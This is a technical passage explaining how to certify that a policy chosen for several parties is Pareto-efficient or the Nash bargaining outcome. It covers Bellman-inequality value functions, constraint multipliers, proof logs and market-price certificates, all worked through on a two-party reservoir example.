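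- Σ λ_i ∇u_i(*x*) + Σ y_j ∇g_j(*x*) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient, the rates at which a function changes with each component of *x*.

For the reservoir, *x* consists of the four plans' probabilities. With weights of 1 and 1, the weighted payoff changes at rates of 12, 10, 14 and 10 as these probabilities increase. The requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 subtracts 14 from each rate. The requirements that no probability is negative add multipliers of 2, 4, 0 and 4, the amounts by which the plans' totals fall short of 14, so every sum is zero.

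Geoffrion proved that if all the functions are concave and every weight is positive, a policy *x* that satisfies the KKT conditions is properly efficient. The weighted payoffs plus the constraints times their multipliers form a concave function whose gradient is zero at *x*, so *x* maximises it. The constraint terms are zero at *x* and at least zero at any other policy that meets the constraints, so no such policy can have a larger weighted payoff. If some weights may be zero, the conditions prove only weak Pareto optimality. *Multiobjective Balanced Gradient Flow* (2025) gives this version for problems without constraints.

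A neural network's payoffs aren't concave in its parameters, so a zero gradient of their weighted sum is evidence only about nearby parameters. A point is *Pareto-stationary* if some nonnegative weights, not all zero, make the parties' weighted gradients sum to zero. To first order, no small change in the parameters then helps everyone. According to *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary. The converse holds for weak optimality when the objectives are convex (concave, if maximised), and for full optimality when they are strictly convex (strictly concave, if maximised).

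A very bad policy can look stationary. Suppose a network always shares the water on day one and repairs the channel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter. At θ = −20, it repairs the channel about twice in a billion runs. Both parties' payoffs then change so slowly with θ (at rates of about 6 and 2 billionths) that the network would pass almost any numerical test for stationarity. Yet a large θ would raise Town's payoff by nearly 3 and Farms' by nearly 1.

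*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* targets Pareto-stationarity, which is a weaker condition than Pareto-optimality. Its Chebyshev method would cover the whole weak frontier only if the algorithm solved each Chebyshev problem optimally, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

A selector can still certify a neural policy, because the three-line proof doesn't involve parameters. The checker needs the network's payoffs in the world model and an upper bound on every policy's weighted total. Value functions can provide that bound when the policy acts over time. With equal weights, the network at θ = −20 scores about 10 against a bound of 14. It would fall short under any other weights too, since (8, 6) is better for both parties. The bound also covers policies that the network can't represent, so a network that is as good as its architecture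 allows may fail the test.

### Discrete choices

When the choices are discrete and lotteries are not allowed, there may be efficient policies that no weights select. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard terms, calling an efficient point *supported* if some weighted sum selects it and *unsupported* otherwise. In an example by Jabs and colleagues with two objectives to minimise, the efficient solutions have values (4, 8), (5, 6) and (6, 3). The middle one is unsupported because an even mixture of the other two would give (5, 5.5). *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that the number of unsupported points may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

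We can still use Benson's test here to check whether another solution has no higher value on any objective and a lower total. To prove that none exists, however, a solver generally has to log a search. Jabs and colleagues log a search that covers every efficient outcome, and each rule that excludes solutions needs a justification that the checker accepts.

In the example, a solution consists of five yes-or-no choices, and the solver has found the one with costs (4, 8). For any other solution, let *s* be 1 if its first cost is below 4 and 0 otherwise, let *t* be 1 if its second cost is below 8 and 0 otherwise, and let *m* be the number of choices on which it agrees with the solution found. The solver first logs the line 5*s* + 5*t* + *m* ≥ 5. This excludes only solutions that differ from the one found and are lower on neither cost, so no better solution is lost.

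The solver then records the solution it found and excludes it too, with the line *m* ≤ 4. Together, the two lines give 5*s* + 5*t* ≥ 1. Since *s* and *t* are whole numbers, *s* + *t* ≥ 1. Any remaining solution must be lower on at least one cost.

Jabs and colleagues tested this on 300 problems from six domains, with two to five objectives and an hour for each problem. Writing the log added little to the solving time, and at most three problems could be solved within the hour without the log but not with it. Checking the log took on average about 19 to 48 times as long as solving with the log switched on, depending on the algorithm. The ratio tended to be higher when the solver had excluded many solutions.

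So a certificate of this kind doesn't save the parties any computation. Its value is that they no longer have to trust the solver.

Solvers and checkers can both contain mistakes. While preparing their experiments, Jabs and colleagues reported bugs in the solver's search engine and in VeriPB, the checker they used. VeriPB also has no built-in support for multiple objectives, so each log begins by defining what "at least as good on every objective" means. VeriPB doesn't confirm that this definition is right or that the log never changes it, so someone has to scan the log separately to check.

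Formally verified checkers for the same format vary in speed. According to *PBLean* (2026), CakePB needed under a second to check a proof that took about 200 seconds inside the proof assistant Lean.

*Scuttle* (Jabs, Berg and Järvisalo, 2026) describes the current version of the solver, which writes certificates for three of its algorithms, all of which look for the whole frontier. Scuttle can also look for a single *leximax* solution, a kind of fair compromise that makes the largest cost as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. This is easier to find. One leximax algorithm solved 208 of 320 test problems within an hour, while the best algorithm for the whole frontier solved 109.

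But Scuttle doesn't write certificates for leximax. For now, a selector who wants to use Scuttle to prove that a policy is the leximax solution would have to certify the whole frontier and let the parties pick that solution from the list. This is possible only on problems where the slower search finishes.

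## How is the proof built for a policy that acts over time?

The three-line proof needs an upper bound on the weighted total of every policy. When there are too many policies to list, a *value function* can provide that bound. It assigns a number to each state, and the checker compares that number with each action available there.

Fix a positive weight for each party. Let r(s, a) be the weighted reward of action *a* in state *s*: each party's reward times its weight, added up. Let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that state s′ comes next, and let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The value function V has to satisfy the *Bellman inequality* for every state and every action available in it:

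V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. So for every action, V(s) must be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of V at the next state.

The reservoir has no discounting, so γ is 1. Weights of 3 for Town and 4 for Farms are among those that work for sharing and repairing. With these weights, V is 34 on day two and 48 on day one, and the checker has five inequalities to confirm:

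| State | Action | Earned now | Next state's number | Sum | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day two | Repair | 34 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Day two | Coast | 21 | 0 | 21 | 34 |
| Day one | Share | 14 | 34 | 48 | 48 |
| Day one | Release to Town | 36 | 0 | 36 | 48 |
| Day one | Release to Farms | 40 | 0 | 40 | 48 |

Sharing and repairing is worth (8, 6), which scores 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48. This equals the number for day one, so the policy is efficient if no policy can score more than 48.

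### Why the first number bounds every policy

The proof tracks a score while any given policy runs. The score is the sum of the discounted weighted rewards so far and the discounted number of the current state. Before the first action, the score is the starting state's number. Each action replaces the current state's number with a reward and the next state's number. By the Bellman inequality, the replacement is no larger on average, so the expected score never rises. At the end there is no next state, and the score consists only of rewards. The policy's expected weighted payoff is therefore at most the starting state's number.

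This argument works for policies that choose actions at random or use the full history. The inequality holds for each action separately, so it also holds for any random mixture of actions, however the policy chose them. If the process never ends, discounting shrinks the leftover term towards zero, so the bound still holds.

If a process has neither discounting nor a last day, the test can accept a number that is too low. Suppose the AI reaches a state where it can only wait, for no reward. Assigning −5 to that state passes the test, because −5 ≥ 0 + (−5), but the true payoff is 0. When no reward is negative, forbidding negative numbers is enough to fix this.

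*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses another convention, common in verification, in which a run that never reaches its target has an infinite total. A certificate for an upper bound then needs a second number for each state, given by a *ranking function*. Every action must have some chance of leading to a state with a smaller rank, which proves that no policy can avoid the target forever.

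Rounding errors can also make the proof fail. If a solver returns 33.9999999 instead of 34 for day two, the answer is accurate enough for most purposes, but the inequality for repairing fails. Chatterjee and colleagues found that rounding errors usually break the inequalities in this way. They fix this by rounding every step in the safe direction, or by making the solver approach the answer more slowly so that each step leaves some slack.

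Numerical rounding can also produce false proofs. *Bellman-Certified Rounding for Sparse Policy Deployment in MDPs* (Peng, 2026) bounds the payoff lost when deployers can only change a policy outright in a few states, instead of shifting its probabilities slightly in many. A bound of zero would prove that nothing is lost, but double-precision arithmetic gave many zeros on cases where exact arithmetic gave none.

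### The matching linear program

The smallest valid number for day one is the solution of a linear program: minimise V(day one) subject to the five inequalities. Its dual looks for the best policy directly, with the policy's occupancies *x* as the variables:

- Maximise 36 *x*(Town) + 40 *x*(Farms) + 14 *x*(share) + 34 *x*(repair) + 21 *x*(coast).
- On day one, *x*(Town) + *x*(Farms) + *x*(share) = 1.
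- On day two, *x*(repair) + *x*(coast) = *x*(share).
- No occupancy is negative.

Both programs have an optimal value of 48. Linear programming duality guarantees that the two values match for every finite MDP with discounting or a last day, so if the selected policy has the largest weighted total, there is a value function that proves it.

The two programs also give the exact amount by which any other policy's weighted payoff falls short of the bound. Call the difference between V and the sum in the table the action's *slack*. It is 12 for the release to Town, 8 for the release to Farms, 13 for coasting, and 0 for sharing and repairing. A policy's shortfall is the sum of each action's slack times the policy's occupancy of that action. For example, the policy worth (8.2, 4.6) releases to Town with probability 0.2 and coasts with probability 0.2, so it falls short by 0.2 × 12 + 0.2 × 13 =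 5, which agrees with its weighted payoff of 43.

So a policy attains the bound exactly when it never uses an action that has slack. This condition is called *complementary slackness*. Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, state it for agents that minimise costs, which reverses the inequalities.

A checker can use this to test a policy without working out its payoff, but only if the checker knows every action the policy might take. It also means one certificate may cover many policies. For example, with weights of 3 and 2, sharing and repairing ties with the release to Town, so the same two numbers (36 and 26) certify every lottery between them.

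The numbers for states that the selected policy never visits can vary somewhat. To certify the release to Town with weights of 2 and 1, the number for day one must be 24, but the number for day two can be anything from 16 to 18. This is useful in large models, because V only has to be exact at the states the policy visits and high enough at all the others.

### Adding floors and ceilings

The floors of 4 don't affect this proof, because sharing and repairing exceeds both. If Farms had negotiated a floor of 7 instead, the best weighted total, still with weights of 3 and 4, would be 46. The AI could reach it by releasing the water to Farms one time in four and otherwise sharing and repairing. This mixed policy is worth (6, 7). The old bound of 48 would still be correct, but it would no longer prove that the AI's policy is the best one allowed.

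We can close the gap by attaching a *multiplier* λ ≥ 0 to the floor of 7 and adding it to Farms' weight. If a policy meets the floor, Farms' payoff above the floor is at least zero, so adding λ times that amount can't lower the policy's total. The new total is at most the value function's bound for the new weights, minus 7λ. With λ = 2, the weights are 3 and 6, the value function's bounds are 42 for day two and 60 for day one, and the policy's original total is at most 60 − 14 = 46.

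Any multiplier that isn't negative gives a valid bound. Multipliers of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give bounds of 48, 47, 46 and 49, so only a multiplier of 2 proves that (6, 7) is optimal. That multiplier is also the rate at which the best total falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor from 7 to 7.5 would lower the best total by 1.

When there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the certificate consists of the multipliers and one value function. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the Bellman inequalities hold for the adjusted rewards, that the policy meets every constraint, and that its payoff reaches the bound.

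Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is a standard reference on these models. For finite models, it again follows from linear programming that some multipliers leave no gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the same for continuous states and actions, as long as the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

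A policy's payoff isn't a concave function of its action probabilities, so the proof of Paternain and colleagues works with occupancies, in which payoffs are linear. If one policy meets a loose floor and another meets a tight floor, averaging their occupancies gives a policy that meets the average floor and achieves the average of their totals. The best total is therefore a concave function of the floors, which is enough to close the duality gap. The result relies on a single known world model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case with uncertain transition probabilities in which a gap remains.

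Even the right multiplier doesn't identify the right policy. With weights of 3 and 6, releasing to Farms scores 60, and so does sharing and repairing. An algorithm that maximises this total could return either. The first is worth only 40 under the original weights, and the second leaves Farms below its floor of 7. Only the lottery that releases to Farms one time in four, and shares and repairs otherwise, meets the floor and reaches 46 under the original weights.

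If a policy is efficient among those that meet the payoff floors, it is efficient among all policies, because anything better for everyone would also meet the floors. With a ceiling on risk, a policy can be efficient among those permitted but not among all policies. Suppose repairs might cause a flood, and the parties' ceiling on flood risk rules them out. A coin toss between the two releases, worth (6, 5), is then efficient among the permitted policies, and weights of 5 and 6 prove it. But sharing and repairing is still better for both parties. A certificate with a multiplier on a risk ceiling therefore proves efficiency only among the policies that the parties' limits allow.

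### The selected policy's own payoff

The bound of 48 applies to both neural networks and lookup tables. To prove that a policy of either kind is optimal, the selector must also prove that the policy's payoff is at least 48.

For a lookup table in a small model, it is easy to bound the policy's payoff from below. One can reverse the Bellman inequality and average it over the policy's actions, so that each state's number is at most what the policy earns now plus the expected number of the next state. With discounting or a finite horizon, the starting state's number is then a lower bound on the payoff.

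Without either, the reversed test can accept a number higher than the policy's payoff. Suppose that on day one the AI can also wait, for no reward, and return to day one. For the policy that always waits, 48 passes the reversed test, since 48 ≤ 0 + 48, yet the policy's payoff is 0. Chatterjee and colleagues deal with a similar problem when proving that some policy reaches a target with at least a given probability. They combine the numbers with a ranking function that proves the policy makes progress.

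Neural policies are harder to certify because nobody can list what a large network does in every state it might reach. The usual alternative is to run the policy many times in the world model. If the weighted total of every run is between 0 and 48, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of 32,000 independent runs, minus 0.5, is a valid lower bound on the policy's expected total in that model with a probability of at least 99.9%. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses simulated runs in this way to certify a minimum performance for a trained policy when an adversary can disturb its observations.

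A guarantee of this kind holds with high probability rather than certainty, and it always leaves a gap below the upper bound, so even an optimal neural policy would only be certified as nearly optimal.

Another statistical method bounds how far a policy falls short of the optimum. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "policy certificates", which a learning algorithm computes from its data after each episode. Each certificate is an upper bound on the current policy's shortfall that holds with a chosen probability. The paper suggests deploying a policy only once this bound is small enough, and cites a proof that the certificates can be computed efficiently for tabular models, which list every state separately.

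Training can't provide the upper bound in the same way, because the bound for a given multiplier is the largest adjusted total that any policy can reach, and a trained policy that fell short of that maximum would make the bound look too small. Paternain and colleagues assume that the training algorithm always comes within a fixed distance of the maximum. In their experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved each step exactly, but shrank more slowly with ordinary policy-gradient training.

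### Models too large to check state by state

A reservoir model with ten water levels, ten soil conditions and a hundred possible weather forecasts already has 10,000 states, and each further variable multiplies the number. *Approximate linear programming*, which *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) credits to Schweitzer and Seidmann (1985), writes V as a weighted sum of a few chosen functions of the state, such as the water level and its square, so the solver only has to find the weights. If the result satisfies every Bellman inequality, it is a valid upper bound, though a loose one if the functions are poorly chosen.

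There is still one inequality to check for each state and action. Many researchers check only a random sample, which breaks the proof. *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes* (2017) explains that de Farias and Van Roy proved an error bound for sampling in 2004, but only for samples from an idealised distribution related to how an optimal policy behaves. Drawing such samples would require already knowing a great deal about the optimal policy. *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation* (2010) adds that a bound on violated inequalities is generally hard to turn into a bound on how bad the resulting policy is.

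Fathi and Lee improve V by repeatedly adding a new function, which they get by applying one step of the Bellman calculation to the current estimate. One of their test problems is a service centre that accepts or rejects several classes of customers. With four classes and 25 servers, the model has 23,751 states, and they enforced every inequality. The best proved error bounds averaged 0.1% to 0.2% of the estimated value, depending on the variant, while a standard set of fixed functions gave an error bound larger than the value itself.

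With ten classes and 100 servers, there are about 47 trillion states. This test used 50,000 random state-action pairs, plus a fixed, hand-designed set. The reported error was only about 0.002% to 0.005%, much smaller than for the small model, but it proves much less because it covers only the states in the fixed set. Fathi and Lee warn that their method can stop without certifying a small error over the whole state space.

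### Letting the policy see the future

Another approach avoids checking every state. Suppose it rains on half of all second days, and both parties get twice as much on day two if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Under the weights 3 and 4, repairing is now worth 68 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so sharing and repairing still scores 48 on average.

If the AI knew the weather in advance, it would share when rain was coming, scoring 14 + 68 = 82, and otherwise release the water to Farms, scoring 40. The average, 61, is a valid upper bound because no policy without foresight can do better than one with it, but the bound is loose.

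Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) tightened such bounds by penalizing the AI for using information it shouldn't have, an approach known as *information relaxation*. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) gives the formal result. The penalty must not lower the average reward of a policy without foresight. A natural choice is the value of the actual next state minus its expected value, which averages zero for such a policy.

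In the example, the penalty subtracts 34 from the score for sharing if it will rain and adds 34 if it won't. Sharing then scores 48 either way, and the bound is exactly 48. A rough guess at the values also gives a valid bound. If the selector guessed that a rainy second day was worth 40 instead of 68, the penalty would subtract or add 20, and the bound would be 51.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) and *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) use such bounds to speed up planning and learning. The bounds are useful for certification because a wrong guess can't make them invalid. A checker only has to solve a problem without uncertainty for each simulated future. But if it averages over a sample of futures, the guarantee is again statistical.

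Ye and Wong (2026), in *Duality and DeepMartingale for High-Dimensional Optimal Switching*, train neural networks to supply the penalties. They study when to switch between modes of operation if each switch costs something, as when an energy company starts and stops a plant. A separately trained policy gives the lower bound, which was close to the upper bound in their high-dimensional tests. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the problem, network size needs to grow only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

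### Learned value functions

A neural network can also represent V, but training doesn't ensure that it satisfies the Bellman inequality everywhere. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that enforcing such constraints directly becomes impractical with neural networks, and penalizes violations instead. In the tabular version, large enough penalties give the same solution as the constraints. But a trained network's values may be too low in states that the training data missed.

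A small violation is easy to correct if someone can prove a limit on its size. Suppose a network assigns 47 to the reservoir's first day and 33 to its second. Repairing on the second day is worth 34, so the inequality for repairing fails by 1. Adding 1 for every remaining step raises the numbers to 49 and 34, which satisfy all the inequalities, so 49 is a valid bound. If the process goes on forever, the amount to add is the largest violation divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is 100 times the largest violation.

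The difficult part is proving that no violation anywhere is larger than the stated amount. Programs for verifying neural networks can sometimes do this. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one such program proves inequalities over a whole region of states. The program computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output for the region, and if these aren't tight enough, it splits the region and tries again. The tutorial applies it to conditions from control theory, such as those used to prove that a system settles down or stays within safe limits. The Bellman inequality has the same general form.

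Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) came closer to a certified value function in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*. They train a network to learn which states a system can reach within a given time, then use an automated solver to search for any point where the network violates the governing equation by more than a tolerance. If the solver finds one, they train the network further around that point and search again. If it finds none, they have proved that the network is within a known distance of the true value function everywhere in the region. As with the repair for the reservoir, that distance grows with the time remaining.

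Their case study has just two state variables, position and velocity. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses a similar loop with techniques meant for larger systems. Both papers are about reachability and safety, not the largest weighted payoff for several parties.

Long horizons make many of these bounds loose even in small models. Peng tested bounds on models with a discount factor of 0.95, where changing the action in one state affects how often the policy visits other states. In the median case, the proved limit on the loss was 402 times the actual loss. Tracking the exact sequence of changes the algorithm made reduced this limit to about twice the actual loss, but the tighter bound covers only that sequence.

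## How can a Nash bargaining outcome be proved correct?

Weights of 3 for Town and 4 for Farms prove that sharing and repairing is efficient, and so do equal weights. But proving that it is also the Nash outcome, which has the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, requires weights in the ratio 3 to 4.

The reason is a simple test. Take any other policy and divide each party's gain under it by the party's gain under the selected policy. If these ratios never add up to more than the number of parties, whichever policy we take, the selected policy has the largest Nash product. In the reservoir the disagreement point is (0, 0), so the gains are just the payoffs, and the selected policy gives 8 and 6:

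| Plan | Town's ratio | Farms' ratio | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to Town | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Release to Farms | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Share, then repair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 48 |
| Share, then coast | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.46 | 25 |

The sum for a lottery is an average of these sums, so no lottery exceeds 2 either. The proof that the test works uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which the product of *n* nonnegative numbers is at most their average raised to the power *n*:

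1. Take any policy that leaves nobody below the disagreement payoff. (The Nash rule ignores all others.) Then none of its ratios is negative.
2. If the ratios add up to at most *n*, their average is at most 1, so their product is at most 1.
3. The product of the ratios is the other policy's Nash product divided by the selected policy's. So the other policy's Nash product is no larger.

The sum of the ratios is also a weighted total, with weights of 1/8 for Town and 1/6 for Farms. Multiplying these weights by 24 gives 3 and 4, so the state values of 34 for day two and 48 for day one also certify the Nash outcome. Dividing the bound of 48 by 24 gives 2, the number of parties.

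The checker computes these weights from the selected policy's gains, so the selector cannot choose them. Other weights also give an upper bound on the Nash product, but a looser one. With equal weights, no policy scores above 14, so the average payoff is at most 7 and the product at most 49. That bound is close to 48 but would only support a claim of approximate optimality.

### Nash's supporting line

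The test never rejects a correct answer if the achievable set is convex, as it is when the parties accept lotteries. Suppose some policy's ratios added up to more than *n*. Switching to that policy with a small probability *t* would multiply the Nash product by about 1 + *t* × (sum − *n*). This is more than 1, so the selected policy couldn't have been the Nash outcome.

This detects the selector who gives Farms the lottery worth (9, 4.5), which is efficient and meets both floors. Compared with that lottery, sharing and repairing has ratios of 8/9 and 6/4.5, which sum to 2.22.

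*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which introduced the rule, contains the argument for two parties. Nash measures each party's utility from the disagreement point and chooses units that put the solution at (1, 1). For the reservoir, that means dividing Town's payoffs by 8 and Farms' by 6. If the coordinates of an achievable point summed to more than 2, some point on the segment between it and (1, 1) would have coordinates whose product is greater than 1. So the whole achievable set lies on one side of the line where the coordinates sum to 2, and touches that line at (1, 1).

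Nash used the line to derive the rule from four conditions that parties might accept in advance. The outcome should be efficient, a symmetric situation should have a symmetric outcome, the units of utility shouldn't matter, and deleting options that the parties wouldn't have chosen should change nothing. Nash drew a symmetric square that contains every achievable point and has one side on the line. If the square were the whole set of options, symmetry and efficiency would require (1, 1). The real options are part of the square and include (1, 1), so deleting the rest of the square doesn't change the outcome.

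*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) proves the bound on the ratios for policies in an MDP with any number of parties and disagreement payoffs of zero. Since the ratios add up to at most *n* and none is negative, no single ratio exceeds *n*. Every party therefore gets at least 1/*n* of the most that any policy could give it, which is easy for a party to check. Town gets 8 out of a possible 12 and Farms gets 6 out of a possible 10, so both get more than half. The paper also shows that a party can end up with barely more than 1/*n* of what it would get if the policy maximised the smallest payoff, so the guarantee can't be improved.

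### Multipliers as market prices

The selector can look for the Nash outcome by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which gives the same answer as maximising their product but makes the problem concave. When the parties are dividing resources, this problem is known as the *Eisenberg–Gale program* (1959).

Suppose two parties divide one unit of each of two resources and get nothing if they disagree. A unit of resource one is worth 3 to the first party and 2 to the second. A unit of resource two is worth 1 to each. The program maximises log u₁ + log u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' payoffs. Its only constraints are that neither party gets a negative amount of either resource and that together they use at most one unit of each.

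Let p_j be the multiplier on the supply of resource *j*, the rate at which the maximum rises as the supply increases. Let v_ij be the value of a unit of resource *j* to party *i*. Giving party *i* more of resource *j* raises log u_i at the rate v_ij/u_i. At the optimum, this rate is at most p_j, and it equals p_j if party *i* receives any of the resource. Otherwise, moving some of the resource from one party to another would raise the sum of the log u_i.

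Rewriting the condition as v_ij/p_j ≤ u_i shows why p_j is a price. The left side is the value party *i* would get per unit of money if resource *j* cost p_j, so a party receives only the resources that give it the most value for money. Everything it receives costs the sum of v_ij/u_i times the amounts, which is u_i/u_i = 1. Each party therefore gets what it would buy with a budget of 1. Economists call this a *Fisher market*, although here nobody needs to pay anything.

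In the example, the prices are 4/3 for resource one and 2/3 for resource two. The first party gets a payoff of 3 ÷ (4/3) = 2.25 per unit of money from resource one and 1.5 from resource two, so it spends its whole budget on three quarters of resource one, for a payoff of 2.25. The second party gets 1.5 per unit of money from either resource. It buys the remaining quarter of resource one for 1/3 and all of resource two for 2/3, for a payoff of 1.5.

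A checker that has the prices and the division tests three things:

- The parties receive all of every resource that has a positive price, and no more than there is.
- Each party spends exactly its budget.
- Each party receives only resources that give it the most value per unit of money.

*Matching Markets* (2021) proves that a division and a set of prices solve the program if and only if they pass these tests. Passing is enough because of the ratio test. At these prices, a bundle is worth at most 2.25 times its cost to the first party, so that party's ratio is at most the bundle's cost. The same is true for the second party, so the two ratios add up to at most the cost of all the resources, which is 4/3 + 2/3 = 2.

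Solving the dual program gives the prices directly. Cole, Devanur and colleagues (2016) point out in *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* that solving it by gradient descent amounts to a familiar market process, in which the price of a good rises when buyers want more of it than is available and falls when they want less.

The selector could even publish only the prices. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (Vazirani, 2010) reduces the check to one maximum-flow computation, which finds how much a network of pipes can carry. In this network, each resource can pass on money up to its price, each party can receive money up to its budget, and money can flow only between a party and the resources that are its best value. The prices are right if the maximum flow reaches every price and budget limit. The flow then shows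 how to divide the resources.

The market tests rely on utilities for which doubling a bundle doubles its value. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) study utilities without this property in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*. Suppose two parties divide one unit of water. The first party values all of it at 1 per unit. The second values the first quarter it receives at 1 per unit and anything beyond that at 0.25 per unit. The Nash outcome gives the second party a quarter of the water, for payoffs of 0.75 and 0.25. In a market with equal budgets, each party would buy half, for payoffs of 0.5 and about 0.31.

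At the program's price of 4/3, the second party's quarter costs only 1/3 of its budget. A checker that required every party to spend its full budget would therefore reject the true Nash outcome and, at a price of 2, accept the equal split. The ratio test still works because it requires only that the achievable set be convex. Garg and colleagues prove one limit on how far the two solutions can differ. At the program's prices, every party gets at least half of the utility that its full budget could buy.

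### States in place of resources

In an MDP, the selector chooses occupancies instead of quantities of resources to maximise the sum of the logarithms. Mandal and Gan give this program for any finite-horizon MDP. The constraints on the occupancies are the same as in the linear program for a weighted total, and their multipliers are the state values. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) derives this correspondence for ordinary MDPs, with one multiplier for each state at each time.

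With weights of 1/8 and 1/6, the state values are 2 for day one and 17/12 for day two. Sharing the water on day one gives a weighted reward of 2/8 + 2/6 = 7/12 and leads to day two, which is worth 17/12, so the total is 2, equal to the value of day one. Releasing to Town on day one gives only 1.5.

The price of the first day equals the parties' combined budgets, as the total price of the two resources did. But they don't divide the days between them, because one action serves both parties. Town spends 1/4 of its budget of 1 on day one and 3/4 on day two, and Farms spends 1/3 of its budget on day one and 2/3 on day two.

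A complete certificate therefore consists of the policy and one value function. The checker confirms that the gains are positive, turns them into weights, tests the Bellman inequalities, and confirms that the value function equals 2 at the starting state. A selector that used the dual program in Mandal and Gan would sometimes fail, because that program also requires the weights to add up to at least 1. This looks like a mistake, since the correct weights add up to only 0.4 when two parties each get a payoff of 5.

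The parties' floors are handled as before, with a multiplier for each. Suppose Farms has negotiated a floor of 7, so that the best permitted outcome under the Nash rule is (6, 7). The gains give weights of 1/6 and 1/7, and the floor's multiplier of 4/21 raises Farms' weight to 1/3. No policy scores above 10/3 with the new weights. For any policy that meets the floor, the multiplier contributes at least 7 × 4/21 = 4/3 of the score, so the policy's ratios add up to at most 10/3 − 4/3 = 2.

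### Disagreement points inside the program

When the disagreement payoffs aren't zero, the program subtracts them inside the logarithms. Nash's own example shows what changes in the certificate. Bill and Jack can barter nine goods but have no money. Without a deal, Bill's goods are worth 12 to him and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill ends up with 24 and Jack with 11, so their gains are 12 and 5. To check this, we divide Bill's value for each good by 12 and Jack's by 5:

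| Good | Value to Bill | Value to Jack | Bill's value ÷ 12 | Jack's value ÷ 5 | Final owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.80 | Jack |
| Whip | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Ball | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Jack |
| Bat | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Box | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Pen | 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Toy | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Knife | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Bill |
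| Hat | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |

Each good goes to the person with the larger weighted value for it, so no other division has a higher weighted total, even if Bill and Jack could split goods or draw lots. This total is 4.2. Their weighted disagreement payoffs add up to 12/12 + 6/5 = 2.2, so their weighted gains can total at most 2.

Vazirani interprets such problems as a market in which the budgets depend on the prices. Each party's budget is 1 plus the ratio of its disagreement payoff to its gain, which is 2 for Bill and 2.2 for Jack. The budgets add up to 4.2, and so do the prices, which are the larger number in each row. In an MDP, the starting state's number has to equal the sum of these budgets.

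Engineers have had to choose whether to treat a required minimum as a disagreement payoff or as a floor. Vazirani describes a wireless router that can serve only one user at a time. The usual method maximises the sum of the logarithms of the users' rates. This sometimes left a user with an unacceptably low rate, so users were allowed to set a minimum. One approach subtracted the minimum from the user's rate inside the logarithm, which treats it as a disagreement payoff. Researchers at Lucent kept the original objective and added the minimum as a constraint. In the reservoir example, a minimum of 7 for Farms leads to (6, 7) if it is a floor, but to (3, 8.5) if it is a disagreement payoff.

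The first approach also made the router's algorithm unstable, because the algorithm divided by its current estimate of each user's gain, which could be close to zero or negative. A checker divides only by the final gains, so it avoids this problem as long as they aren't tiny.

There may also be no agreement that benefits everyone. The selector can prove this with a linear program that maximises the smallest gain. If the disagreement point were (9, 5), weights of 1 and 1 would prove it, since the disagreement point has a weighted total of 14 and no policy has a higher one. Vazirani's algorithm produces a proof of this kind whenever it finds that no such agreement exists.

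### One set of payoffs, many policies

If two policies both have the largest Nash product, each party must get the same payoff under both. The ratios of the *n* parties' gains over the disagreement point under one policy to their gains under the other have a product of 1, so their geometric mean is 1. If their sum is at most *n*, their arithmetic mean is at most 1. The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal, so every ratio is 1.

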